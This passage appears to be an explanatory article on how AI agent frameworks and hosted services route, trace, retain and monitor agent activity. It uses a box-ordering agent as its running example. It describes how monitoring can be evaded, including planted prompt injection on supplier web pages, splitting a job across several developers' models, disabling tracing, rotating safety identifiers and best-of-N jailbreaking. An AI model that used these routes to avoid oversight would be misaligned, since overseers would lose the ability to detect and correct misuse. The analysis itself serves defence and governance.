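Configuration is moving back into developers' own code. OpenAI had replaced assistants with hosted prompts, but its *Deprecations* page records that in June 2026 it announced it would retire these too, on 30 November, along with Agent Builder, a visual editor for designing agents. It advised developers to move the prompt's content into application code, where a 2023 scaffold had kept it. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one builder observed that "the state keeps getting pushed into your own code", and added that at least OpenAI would have nothing hosted left to withdraw. That is true of configuration, but OpenAI will still store conversations and now offers more hosted tools than before.

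The closure showed a drawback of hosted memory. Builders can no longer retrieve a thread's messages through the API, and in its migration guide, OpenAI tells them to use copies from their own applications. Any builder who relied on OpenAI to keep the history and did not export it in time has no copy.

The Responses API also had gaps. In the forum thread *Assistants API beta deprecation*, a builder whose users uploaded Word documents for summaries reported that the new API did not accept these files. OpenAI added support for more file types in February 2026, six months before the Assistants API shut down.

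OpenAI has been steering builders toward the Responses API. OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* recommends it for all new projects, although Chat Completions remains available. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI went further and required the Responses API for tool calling, though the model otherwise works in Chat Completions. Builders who use the Responses API can still resend the history by hand and run every tool locally.

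### The supplier order with hosted tools

The agent that orders cardboard boxes makes five tool calls: three lookups, a script and an email. With the Responses API as it stood in May 2025, the builder could declare all the tools in one request:

```json
{
  "model": "gpt-4.1",
  "input": "Compare box suppliers A, B and C. Email an order to the best.",
  "tools": [
    {"type": "web_search_preview"},
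    {"type": "code_interpreter", "container": {"type": "auto"}},
    {
      "type": "function",
      "name": "send_email",
      "description": "Send an email from the purchasing account",
      "parameters": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "to": {"type": "string"},
          "body": {"type": "string"}
        },
        "required": ["to", "body"]
      }
    }
  ]
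}
```

OpenAI runs the tools named in the first two entries, so the builder doesn't have to describe them or write code for them. OpenAI's servers look up the three suppliers and run the comparison script in a sandbox. The model then requests `send_email`, and the response ends. The office computer sends the email and makes a second request with the function's result and the ID of the first response. The model replies that it has placed the order.

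The number of calls that OpenAI could carry out rose in stages:

| Tool call | Scaffold, early 2023 | Assistants API, November 2023 | Responses API, March 2025 | Responses API, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up supplier A | Builder | Builder | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Look up supplier B | Builder | Builder | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Look up supplier C | Builder | Builder | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Run the comparison script | Builder | OpenAI | Builder | OpenAI |
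| Email the order | Builder | Builder | Builder | Builder |
| **Calls OpenAI carries out** | **0** | **1** | **3** | **4** |

The office computer now makes two requests instead of six and delivers one tool result instead of fifteen. But the builder loses the chance to filter planted instructions out of the suppliers' pages. The builder's code could have done this when the office computer fetched the pages, but hosted search passes them to the model before that code can inspect them. Hosted search also covers only the public web, so builders would still need their own function for a supplier that shows prices only to logged-in customers.

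OpenAI knows what its search returned and what the script printed because both ran on its own servers. The email is the one step that commits the company to spending money, and OpenAI still relies on what the builder's function returns to know what happened there, as it did in early 2023. That changes only if the email provider runs an MCP server and the builder connects it. OpenAI's servers would then send the order to the provider and receive the provider's response directly.

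## The agent loop as a library and as a hosted service

Even with the Responses API, a program on the office computer has to run the builder's own functions and decide whether to call the model again. In early 2023, application builders wrote that program themselves or took it from an open-source project. Since 2024, model developers have also written such programs, which builders can get as a library or as a hosted service.

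A first-party library is code that a model developer writes and a builder downloads and runs on the builder's own machine. A first-party service runs on the developer's servers, and the builder reaches it through an API. The same agent loop can come in either form, but the form affects how much the developer can see. A library sends the developer the same model requests that LangChain would have sent, plus any reports the developer has programmed it to make. A service runs the loop on the developer's servers, so the developer knows each step without needing a report.

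### Swarm and the Agents SDK

OpenAI published its first agent library, Swarm, in 2024. The notes released with the code, *Swarm (experimental, educational)*, describe it as an officially unsupported teaching example that builders should not use in production. The Decoder reported that Swarm ran mostly on the client side (the builder's machine) and stored nothing between calls. Some builders used it in production anyway, and by March 2025 OpenAI was counting several successful deployments among its customers.

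The Agents SDK (software development kit) replaced Swarm on 11 March 2025, the day the Responses API came out. An "agent" in this library is a set of instructions for a model plus the tools it may use. The library runs the loop for one or more agents. It also provides handoffs between agents, checks called guardrails, and traces, which record each run.

The Agents SDK is open source, so anyone can read and copy the code, though OpenAI accepts changes only from its own list of collaborators. At launch, the SDK worked with other companies' models if the provider offered an interface in the style of Chat Completions, and OpenAI now says it supports more than 100 other models. When a builder runs OpenAI's loop on a competitor's model, OpenAI receives no model requests.

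### One handoff

Suppose the box manufacturer splits its supplier agent in two, so that the agent reading suppliers' web pages can't send email. In the Agents SDK, the builder could write:

```python
ordering_agent = Agent(
    name="Ordering agent",
    instructions="Email the order to the chosen supplier.",
    tools=[send_email],
)

research_agent = Agent(
    name="Research agent",
    instructions="Compare suppliers A, B and C, then hand over.",
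    tools=[WebSearchTool()],
    handoffs=[ordering_agent],
)
```

Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Agents SDK*, observed that the library treats the other agent almost like a tool. OpenAI's *Handoffs* confirms this: the model sees a handoff to a "Refund Agent" as a tool named `transfer_to_refund_agent`. The supplier job would go as follows:

1. The library sends OpenAI the research agent's instructions, the user's request and two tools, web search and `transfer_to_ordering_agent`.
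2. OpenAI's servers run the searches. The model settles on supplier B and calls `transfer_to_ordering_agent`.
3. The library, on the office computer, recognises the name. It swaps in the ordering agent's instructions and tools, and keeps the conversation so far.
4. The library sends OpenAI a new request with that conversation, and the model calls `send_email`.
5. The office computer sends the email.

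Both "agents" can be the same model with different instructions. The switch between them happens on the office computer, and OpenAI receives a tool call followed by a request with a new system message. The call is easy to recognise by its default name, but the builder can change that name.

By default, the new agent receives the whole earlier conversation, including anything supplier C planted on its web page. The builder can add an input filter, a function that edits the history before the new agent gets it, and the library includes one that removes tool calls. This filter would keep the ordering agent from reading C's page directly, but an attack could still reach it through the research agent's recommendation, which the planted text might have influenced.

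Builders can also use the manager-style arrangement described in OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs*, in which the main agent calls specialist agents as tools and remains responsible for the final answer.

### One guardrail

A guardrail is a function the builder writes to check what goes into or comes out of an agent. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* gives the example of a customer support agent that shouldn't do people's maths homework. A user writes "Can you solve 2x + 3 = 11 for me?" The guardrail function passes the message to a second agent that only checks whether it is homework. That agent returns a structured answer with `is_math_homework` set to true. The function then triggers its "tripwire", the library raises an error and stops the run, and the builder's program prints "Guardrail blocked the request."

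By default, the library starts the check and the main agent together to save time, so the agent may already have used tokens and run tools if the check fails. In blocking mode, the main agent waits for the check to pass. An agent that can email orders needs this mode, because otherwise it could send an email before the check finished. The library can also pause a run until a person approves a particular tool call, the confirmation step OpenAI recommended in 2023.

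The builder decides what a guardrail looks for, so it enforces the builder's rules and not necessarily OpenAI's usage policies. In the JavaScript version of the library, tool guardrails, which check individual tool calls, apply only to functions the builder has defined. They don't check calls to hosted tools or to the library's built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and editing files.

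### Where the traces go

In its March 2025 launch post, OpenAI wrote that customers had struggled to build dependable agents "without sufficient visibility or built-in support". It meant customers' visibility into their own agents, and it presented tracing as a way for builders to debug and improve their products. But the library sends the traces to OpenAI's servers, where builders view them in a dashboard.

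OpenAI's *Configuring the SDK* confirms that tracing is on by default and uses the same access key as the model requests. *Tracing*, the library's guide to the feature, describes a trace as the record of one complete run. It consists of spans, each covering one operation with a start and an end time. The library collects them on the builder's machine and sends them to OpenAI in batches every few seconds. OpenAI's *Tracing module* lists the contents of each kind of span:

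| Event | What the library exports |
|---|---|
| An agent runs | Its name, tools, possible handoffs and type of output |
| A model call through the Responses API | The ID of the response |
| A model call through Chat Completions or to another company's model | Input, output, model name, settings and token use |
| A function runs | The function's name, input and output |
| A handoff | The names of the two agents |
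| A guardrail runs | Its name and whether it stopped the run |

OpenAI receives most of this text anyway when the agent uses its models, but it might not otherwise receive the function's output. With default tracing, the library exports what the `send_email` function returned, even if the builder's code never calls the model again. If the function wrongly returns "sent", the trace contains the same error.

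Traces also link separate requests. A ReAct-style scaffold sends a series of model requests, and the developer has to infer which ones belong to the same job. A trace gives the whole run one ID, records the order of its steps, and can include another ID that links runs from the same conversation.

OpenAI can also receive traces from agents that use other companies' models. Builders can supply an OpenAI key just for tracing, which is free. The traces then include the other model's input and output, which OpenAI would not otherwise receive.

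Builders can easily prevent all this. They can switch tracing off with an environment variable, with one line of code, or for a single run. They can also keep tracing on but leave out the inputs and outputs of models and functions, or send the traces somewhere other than OpenAI. Grafana Labs' *Observing agentic AI workflows with Grafana Cloud* shows how to send an agent's traces to Grafana's monitoring service instead with a few lines of code. Tracing is unavailable to organisations under zero data retention (ZDR), an arrangement in which OpenAI does not keep a customer's prompts and responses after processing them.

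Oversight through tracing therefore depends on the builder's cooperation. OpenAI gets the fullest record from builders who accept the defaults. Anyone using an agent for fraud has a reason to turn tracing off, and so does a law firm or hospital with confidential files. OpenAI's *Integrations and observability* lists two uses for traces, finding out what happened in one run and collecting examples for evaluating the agent. It does not list detecting misuse, though a record that helps a builder find a fault could also help an investigator.

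### Google's and Anthropic's libraries

Google released its own open-source library, the Agent Development Kit, in April 2025. It too runs on the builder's machine or a server the builder chooses, and it accepts other companies' models as well as Google's Gemini.

Anthropic started from a finished product, Claude Code, a coding agent that reads and edits a project's files and runs commands. The Claude Code SDK gave builders the software underlying that agent. In September 2025 Anthropic renamed it the Claude Agent SDK, citing its use for agents "beyond coding tasks". The library also stopped using Claude Code's system prompt by default, so an agent for reviewing contracts no longer starts with instructions meant for coding.

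The Claude Agent SDK comes with more ready-made tools than Swarm did. According to Anthropic, it can work with files, execute code, search the web, start subagents (additional agents that handle part of the job) and condense long conversations automatically. The builder can allow or block specific tools and attach "hooks", which are the builder's own commands that run when the agent uses a tool. The loop runs on the builder's machine, but the model runs in the cloud. The library can reach Claude through Anthropic or through Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, those companies' services for using AI models.

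Anthropic handles the record of a run, called a trace, differently from OpenAI. Anthropic's *Observability with OpenTelemetry* explains how builders can export traces in OpenTelemetry, a common format, to a destination they pick, such as Datadog, Grafana or their own server. Builders can see which tools the agent called, how long each model request took and where something failed.

Anthropic also collects some data for itself. *Claude Agent SDK*, its page for the JavaScript version, lists usage data such as whether users accepted or rejected suggested code, "associated conversation data", and feedback that users send with the `/bug` command. The example about code reflects the library's origin in Claude Code and doesn't fit a purchasing agent well. "Associated conversation data" is broad, and Anthropic refers builders to a separate policy for how it uses what it collects. It says it limits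 how long it keeps sensitive information and restricts access to users' sessions. The notice shows that the library can send data back to Anthropic, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic learns much about what an agent did on the builder's machine.

### A standard that outside tools adopted

In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agent programs to tools. Any company could build it into its products without Anthropic's permission. If five agent programs each need their own connector for 20 tools, developers have to write 100 connectors. If all of them follow MCP, developers only have to add support for it 25 times, once for each program and each tool.

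An agent connects to an MCP server through a part of its software called the client. The client requests a list of the server's tools, and the server returns their names, descriptions and schemas. The agent's software then presents the tools to the model much like functions. When the model requests one, the client forwards the request to the server and passes the result back to the model. OpenAI's ChatGPT plugins had worked in a similar way in 2023, but only inside ChatGPT.

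OpenAI now uses MCP, its competitor Anthropic's standard, throughout its agent products. Its Agents SDK supports MCP, and it runs an MCP server that lets agents consult its technical documentation. Other companies run MCP servers too, and one of OpenAI's sample agents uses MCP to fetch documents from Notion, a note-taking service. These examples show that companies adopted the standard, but not how much agent activity passes through it.

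Under MCP, either the model developer or the builder can run the client, and that choice determines what the developer handles. OpenAI's Agents SDK supports both. With hosted MCP, OpenAI's servers relay requests and results, as in the shopping-cart example. With local MCP, the builder's program makes the connection. OpenAI's example starts a server on the builder's computer that reads files from one folder. OpenAI recommends local MCP for builders who want to control connections, filter results or approve calls themselves. With local MCP, OpenAI receives the text that the builder's program passes to the model, plus the trace if the builder has left tracing on.

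### Agent Builder

OpenAI moved further into services on 6 October 2025 with AgentKit, a bundle of tools for making and testing agents. OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) describes its main tool, Agent Builder, as a canvas on which builders connected agents, tools and guardrails by dragging boxes. In one sample, a guardrail checks a customer's message for attempts to get round the model's restrictions, and an agent then classifies the message. Depending on the result, another agent handles a return, tries to keep the customer, or answers a question. A final guardrail checks the reply for made-up facts.

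The bundle also included ChatKit, for putting an agent's chat window into a website or app, and a Connector Registry, where a company's administrators could manage links to services such as Dropbox and Google Drive. Ramp, a financial software company, said Agent Builder had cut months of work to a couple of hours. OpenAI chose this testimonial for its launch post, and Ramp was describing how quickly it built an agent, not how well the agent worked.

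OpenAI scheduled Agent Builder to close on 30 November 2026, less than 14 months after its launch. It kept ChatKit and suggested two replacements for Agent Builder. Builders who want to keep their workflow as code can move from the hosted service to the Agents SDK, a library that runs the loop on a machine they control. Others can use Workspace Agents, which stay inside ChatGPT.

### The Agents API

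Earlier in 2026 OpenAI had updated the Agents SDK so that agents could handle files and run commands in sandboxes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* describes three options builders had at the time. Frameworks that work with any model are flexible but often don't make full use of the best models. A model developer's own library fits its models more closely but often doesn't let builders see much of how the scaffold works. Managed services are easier to deploy but restrict where an agent runs and how it reaches sensitive data.

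On 10 September 2026 OpenAI launched a managed service, in public beta, that partly lifts that last restriction. *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) says that OpenAI runs the scaffold from Codex, its coding agent, while the builder chooses where to host the sandbox in which the agent's commands run. It can be on OpenAI's servers, on the builder's own infrastructure, or with one of nine partners, including Cloudflare, Oracle and Vercel. The scaffold is open source, so builders can read its code even though OpenAI operates it.

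The builder starts a session by specifying a model, instructions, tools and an environment, then gives the agent a task. OpenAI's servers call the model, send its commands to the sandbox, receive the results and call the model again. They also handle compaction and recover the session after a failure. The builder's application can follow the agent's progress, redirect it mid-task, or return to the session later with another task. OpenAI charges for model tokens, its tools and any sandbox it hosts, but not for running the loop.

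Anthropic also has a managed service, called Managed Agents. It names "who runs the agent" as one difference between this service and the Claude Agent SDK.

For the supplier agent, the choice between library and service, and then between sandboxes, assigns the work like this:

| Job | Agents SDK | Agents API, builder's sandbox | Agents API, OpenAI's sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to call the model again | Builder's machine | OpenAI | OpenAI |
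| Searching the web with the hosted tool | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Running the comparison script in the sandbox | Builder's machine | Builder's machine | OpenAI |
| Emailing the order with the builder's function | Builder's machine | Builder's machine | Builder's machine |
| Recording the steps | Builder's machine, with a copy to OpenAI by default | OpenAI | OpenAI |

The Agents SDK column assumes a sandbox on the builder's machine.

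The Agents API records each session in detail. OpenAI's *Tracing*, its guide to the feature, describes a real turn (one cycle of work on a task) that lasted 97 seconds and used 252,468 tokens. A main agent started two subagents, one of which ran a command while the other fetched two documents from Notion. The trace contains 11 model responses and 10 tool calls, each listed under the agent that made it. OpenAI's *Observability and usage* adds that a builder can look up which subagent ran a particular command.

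Six of those ten tool calls only coordinated the agents: two started subagents, three waited for them and one sent input. The other four ran the command, fetched the documents and tried out a demonstration tool. Counting tool calls would therefore overstate how much this agent did outside its own scaffold.

When the builder supplies the sandbox, OpenAI's record of what happens there is limited to the commands its servers send and whatever the machine returns. Suppose the agent runs a script called `order.py`, which emails supplier B and prints "done". The trace would contain the command and the word "done". If the model wrote the script during the session, OpenAI would also have the script's text and could work out that it sends email. If the builder had put the script there beforehand and the model never opened it, only the file's name would indicate what the script does.

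Builders who host their own sandbox keep files and programs off OpenAI's machines, but OpenAI still stores each session, including the conversation, so that the agent can resume it. OpenAI does not offer zero data retention (ZDR) for the Agents API, even to these builders.

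## What an agent sends to the model developer, and what is kept

A hosted agent session leaves a longer record with OpenAI than a LangChain agent did in 2023. Whether OpenAI therefore sees more of what agents do depends on what "seeing" means. It can mean four things:

- *Receiving*: the agent's data reaches the developer's servers.
- *Keeping*: the developer stores the data after it has answered the request.
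- *Examining*: the developer's software or staff check the data for misuse or malfunction.
- *Intervening*: the developer can block an action or stop the agent.

A developer can check a request while the model answers it and then discard the text. It can also keep a month of logs that nobody opens.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) assesses three measures for learning who uses AI agents, and where, why and how they use them. It deals mainly with "deployers", the companies that run a model and serve it to users. For an API, the deployer is usually the model developer.

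*Activity logs* are stored records of an agent's inputs and outputs that investigators can use later to work out what happened. Some harms appear slowly, so Chan and colleagues thought that logs might have to outlast the agent, and that investigators might have to combine the logs of several agents.

In *real-time monitoring*, a deployer's software checks the agent's activity as it happens and can pause a suspicious action until the user confirms it. This doesn't require stored logs. Chan and colleagues compared it to a filter in a messaging app that deletes a harmful message without saving the chat. Because the software has to decide at once, it works best for enforcing clear rules, such as a ban on a particular tool.

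*Agent identifiers* mainly help outsiders, who can use them to see that they are dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. A request to an email provider could include the identifier as an extra line in its header. If the email turned out to be part of a scam, the provider could report the identifier, and the deployer could look up the agent.

Chan and colleagues proposed no measure for receiving a model's inputs and outputs, because whoever runs the model gets them by default. Examining them is harder. Kolt (2025) argues in the law review article *Governing AI Agents* that monitoring might fail for agents that act at great speed and scale and make decisions people can't interpret. Automated checks can help with the speed, but storing more data doesn't make decisions easier to interpret.

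### The supplier order through four channels

Suppose the box manufacturer runs its supplier job today on an OpenAI model, with default settings and one tool call at a time. It could use an open scaffold that describes the tools in the prompt, function calling with its own tools, the Responses API with hosted tools, or an Agents API session in OpenAI's sandbox. In this example, the first two go through Chat Completions.

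| | Open scaffold | Function calling | Responses API | Agents API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls OpenAI handles | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Requests from the office computer | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2, plus any setup |
| Tools the builder runs | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Tools OpenAI runs | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Tool results that reach OpenAI | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Abuse monitoring log | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
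| Other stored record | None | None | 30 days | Until deleted |

All five tool results reach OpenAI in every column, as they did in early 2023, unless the builder's code stops as soon as the email is sent. Hosted tools therefore added little to what OpenAI receives in a job like this one, but they made four of the results more trustworthy, because OpenAI's own servers produced them. Hosted sessions also made the record longer.

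OpenAI's power to intervene grew as well. With an open scaffold, it can refuse to run the model or close the customer's account, but it can't stop a script already running on the office computer. With hosted tools, it can decline to run the script. In an Agents API session, it can also stop the loop. In all four channels, OpenAI can't recall the order once the office computer has received the request to email it.

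When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it added "misalignment monitoring" to supported Responses API requests. These checks can raise an alert or stop a conversation for review, but the agent keeps working while they run. A check that finishes a few seconds late could prevent the agent's next action but not an email already sent. In October, OpenAI added an automatic review to the Agents API, in which a model approves or denies certain tool and permission requests before the agent can act on them. Builders must switch this review on and pay for the extra tokens.

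### When another company's model takes a step

All of these counts assume that OpenAI's model does the whole job. Suppose the builder's scaffold uses OpenAI's model to look up the suppliers and a competitor's model for the rest. OpenAI handles only the first three model calls, in which it receives supplier A's page twice and supplier B's page once. It also sees the request to look up supplier C, but supplier C's page, the script, its output and the order go to the competitor, so the job looks to OpenAI like an unfinished price survey.

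OpenAI misses much less if the competitor's model only writes the comparison script and OpenAI's model then resumes. If the scaffold passes on the full history, OpenAI receives the script and its output with the next request. If it passes on only the sentence "B is the best choice", OpenAI's model writes an order, but OpenAI never receives the comparison behind it.

Chan and colleagues anticipated that a user could combine models from different deployers, and that each deployer's part might look too minor to deserve attention. A malicious user could split the work this way to avoid notice, or bypass deployers altogether by running a downloadable model on private hardware.

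Other companies still see parts of the job. The email provider knows whether the order went out, but the model developer may not. Chan and colleagues suggested that tool providers could refuse agents that lack an identifier from a trusted deployer. They noted that an agent can avoid the interface that checks for identifiers by operating a website the way a person does. They also noted that if useful tools accept only certified agents, users come under pressure to buy from a few large deployers, however invasive those companies' logging is.

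### What OpenAI keeps

In its guide to customers' data, OpenAI distinguishes two kinds of stored data. *Abuse monitoring logs* help it enforce its usage policies. They can contain prompts, responses and the results of automated classifiers. *Application state* is data that a feature needs in order to work, such as a saved conversation. These were the rules for the main parts of the API in late November 2026:

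| Part of the API | Abuse monitoring logs | Application state | Eligible for ZDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat Completions | 30 days | None by default | Yes |
| Responses | 30 days | 30 days by default | Yes |
| Conversations | Until deleted | Until deleted | No |
| Agents API | 30 days | Until deleted | No |
| Uploaded files | 30 days | Until deleted | No |

OpenAI keeps stored responses for *at least* 30 days but abuse logs for *up to* 30 days, unless the law requires it to keep the logs longer or it needs them to protect someone from harm.

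Application state can last much longer than the logs, but OpenAI stores it to run the product, so it may keep a session for a year without anyone checking it. In the extreme case of the Assistants API, OpenAI's rule was to keep threads indefinitely unless the builder deleted them, and the guide still listed that rule three months after the API closed. If the rule still holds, OpenAI has conversations that builders can no longer retrieve through the API.

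Zero data retention (ZDR) removes customers' content from the abuse logs. It also switches off storage in Chat Completions and Responses, even if a customer's code turns it on. Customers need OpenAI's approval for ZDR and are responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies. A milder option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, also keeps content out of the logs but lets customers use features that store data.

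Of the four kinds of seeing, ZDR limits only keeping. OpenAI still receives every prompt, its automated systems still check each one, and it can still block a request. There are also exceptions:

- If a builder with ZDR uses an ineligible feature, such as Conversations, OpenAI may store the data anyway.
- If a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material in an image, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review.
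- If the agent uses an MCP server, the company that runs the server follows its own retention policy.
- OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw ZDR for particular models from a particular customer, with written notice, if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read content that classifiers flag.

The 2026 table does not apply to 2023, when three of the five parts of the API it covers did not yet exist. Defaults also change. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI extended the default time it keeps cached prompts to 24 hours for organisations without zero data retention (ZDR).

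OpenAI dates its promise not to train on API data without the customer's consent to 1 March 2023. Chan and colleagues found in providers' 2023 documents that some cloud companies already offered certain customers language models without logging, provided that use was monitored for abuse in real time. Google still kept logs for 72 hours under its "no logging" option. Microsoft's terms for OpenAI's models on Azure also let some customers turn off safety filters. Developers and cloud companies were therefore already selling exemptions from having data kept, and in some cases from having it examined, before they sold hosted agents.

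### Which user, and what reasoning

OpenAI can tell from the access key which customer sent a request, but that customer may run an app with thousands of users. Builders can add a `safety_identifier`, a value that stands for one end user. Since June 2026, they have been able to use a dashboard to see the Responses API requests that OpenAI blocked, sorted by these values.

The identifier lets OpenAI connect requests from the same person, which it must do to notice a pattern in them. This depends on the builder's honesty, because a builder who wanted to hide a pattern could send a new value with each request. Unlike the agent identifiers that Chan and colleagues proposed, this one stands for a user rather than an agent, and it goes to OpenAI rather than to the supplier or the email provider.

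OpenAI also holds its models' reasoning, and builders get at most a summary of it. If the purchasing agent picks supplier B for a bad reason, the full explanation may exist only on OpenAI's servers, even if the manufacturer has kept every request and response it exchanged with OpenAI. Chan and colleagues listed internal reasoning among the things an activity log could record, but here only the model developer can record it.

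### Anthropic's retention rule

In June 2026 Anthropic ended zero data retention (ZDR) for its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* said Anthropic would keep prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offered the models. OpenAI's abuse logs also last 30 days by default, but Anthropic's customers could no longer opt out of retention for these models. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned businesses that the rule overrode ZDR agreements they had already negotiated.

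Anthropic's reason was that some attacks can only be seen across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also consist of requests that each look harmless. Anthropic's later announcement, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, added stolen credentials. Requests made with a bank's stolen access key look like the bank's own until someone compares them with its earlier traffic.

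The argument is strong for work spread over separate conversations or accounts, but weaker for a single run of a simple agent. The sixth request in the supplier job contains everything that came before it, so a classifier that checks only that request still checks the whole job. Subagents weaken this protection, because each one may receive only its own part of the task.

OpenAI agreed with Anthropic about the problem. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another, which together might point to a cyberattack. Axios also quoted a risk report in which Anthropic predicted that its rule would be "unpopular with customers" and could hurt its business, especially if competitors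 didn't follow. This prediction makes it harder to dismiss the safety argument as a pretext.

By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags something, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

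### Why customers objected

These limits did not satisfy many businesses. A consultant quoted in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) said many companies had an "almost allergic reaction" to the rule. He spoke anonymously because his firm works closely with Anthropic.

Part of the objection was legal and practical. Banks, hospitals and law firms often have to control who sees certain information, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. Anthropic's customers told it that whenever another company held their data, they had to notify their own clients and update contracts. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, covers personal data and allows companies to store it if they have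 a lawful basis, so Willing's claim that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR is too broad. But a company that has promised its clients not to share their data may still be unable to accept the retention requirement.

The other part was some executives' fear that AI companies would learn how their businesses worked and then compete with them. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said "You essentially pay for intelligence twice", meaning once in money and once in know-how. Microsoft sells its own cloud services and AI products, so it gains if customers share this fear. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that they don't train on business customers' data. Security experts told Forlini that a developer might still learn from the data in subtler ways.

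Agents make the privacy problem worse. Someone who asks a chatbot about a contract chooses to give it the contract, but an agent that can search a company's files, email and databases may send the developer material that nobody at the company chose to share.

### Private Safety Processing and Anthropic's answer

On 19 August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a way to look for patterns without giving its staff access to customers' text (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). Automated systems compare related interactions, and if they find a risk, OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer gets the full alert and can share the content with OpenAI, for instance to appeal.

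Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by a consultancy, summarises how the storage works:

1. A safety classifier refers an interaction for further checks, or a sampling policy selects it.
2. OpenAI's system encrypts the prompt and response.
3. It writes them to the customer's own cloud storage, where the record expires after 30 days. The customer may not set it to expire sooner.
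4. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record, but no copy.

So "zero retention" here means that a record exists but OpenAI doesn't hold it. The selection in the first step could also be a weakness, because if every step of an attack looks innocent, the classifier may refer none of them. The system would then depend on sampling to catch enough of them.

Outsiders had little way to check the design at first. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that the technical details were not yet public. OpenAI began the rollout in September. The underlying methods include confidential computing, which processes data in protected hardware meant to keep out even the server's operator, and remote attestation, which lets an outsider verify what software a server is running. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who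 leads this work at OpenAI, argues that these methods give stronger guarantees than a written policy, but also lists unsolved difficulties, including appeals, incidents and software updates.

Anthropic changed its approach within two weeks of OpenAI's preview. On 1 September, it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), designed with more than 100 customers. EFS lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic, and flags go to the customer's security team. The Stack reported that customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, which is more precise than Willing's headline that Anthropic had dropped its retention requirement.

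The 30-day rule remains Anthropic's default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now lists six models under the rule, up to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Eligible customers can use the Fable models with ZDR for internal business applications until they move to EFS. Anthropic may withdraw this exception, and its real-time classifiers check that traffic too.

| | Anthropic's default | OpenAI's ZDR with Private Safety Processing | EFS with customer storage and automated review |
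|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the record | Anthropic or the cloud platform | Customer | Customer |
| What automated systems can compare | 30 days of traffic | Selected interactions from 30 days | A rolling window of traffic |
| Who can read flagged content | Approved reviewers | Customer | Customer |

OpenAI and Anthropic now agree that deploying their best models safely requires some record of past requests, and that customers with sensitive data should be able to hold that record themselves. They still differ on who acts on a warning. OpenAI gets a signal that it can use for enforcement. Anthropic says that under EFS the flags go directly to customers and "their people take it from there".

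Sending the flags to the customer works well when the customer is the victim, as with a stolen access key, or when its agent has gone beyond its instructions, but badly when the customer is the attacker. Anthropic reduces that risk by limiting EFS to eligible organisations, but a dishonest employee on the customer's security team could still ignore a flag. Attacks spread over several customers are also harder to catch if each customer's records are stored separately under separate keys.

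EFS entered public beta in late November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that EFS alerts, called Safety Cases, contain neither prompts nor responses. A security team therefore has to look up the conversation in its own storage to judge whether an alert was right. When customers reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock or a Google-managed deployment, Amazon or Google, rather than Anthropic, runs the safeguards that examine the agent's traffic, and the data stays in that company's environment.

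Stricter retention can also drive away customers whose traffic a developer wants to monitor. Forlini found companies considering open models they could run on their own equipment, although these take more expertise to operate and may be less capable. If a manufacturer moved its purchasing agent to such a model, the agent would no longer send any data to OpenAI or Anthropic.

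## What usage monitoring has found in agents

Most published findings about what customers do with AI agents come from Anthropic, which has reported results from its usage monitoring since early 2025. OpenAI added a monitoring system aimed at agents in September 2026. Both companies choose what to publish, and outsiders can't check the traffic behind it.

Some of these findings needed only the data that any scaffold sends with a model request: the prompt, the tool calls and their results, and the account they came from. Others needed data that only the developer's own product supplied, such as a record of which requests belonged to the same session. Only the second kind is evidence that first-party agents let developers see more.

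### Harms that appear only in aggregate

When Anthropic released computer use in October 2024, it expected spam and fraud, as well as harms it couldn't list in advance. Its usual monitoring relied on classifiers, programs that rate one interaction at a time for known kinds of harm. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues explained why that wasn't enough in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, published in February 2025. A request to click a button on a web page could come from someone testing the page or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A single click looks the same in both cases, so the fraud is visible only in the pattern of many clicks.

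Anthropic's answer was hierarchical summarization, which works in two stages:

1. A language model condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and screenshots, into a few hundred tokens. The summary records what the user wanted, any real-world outcome, and details such as the language used.
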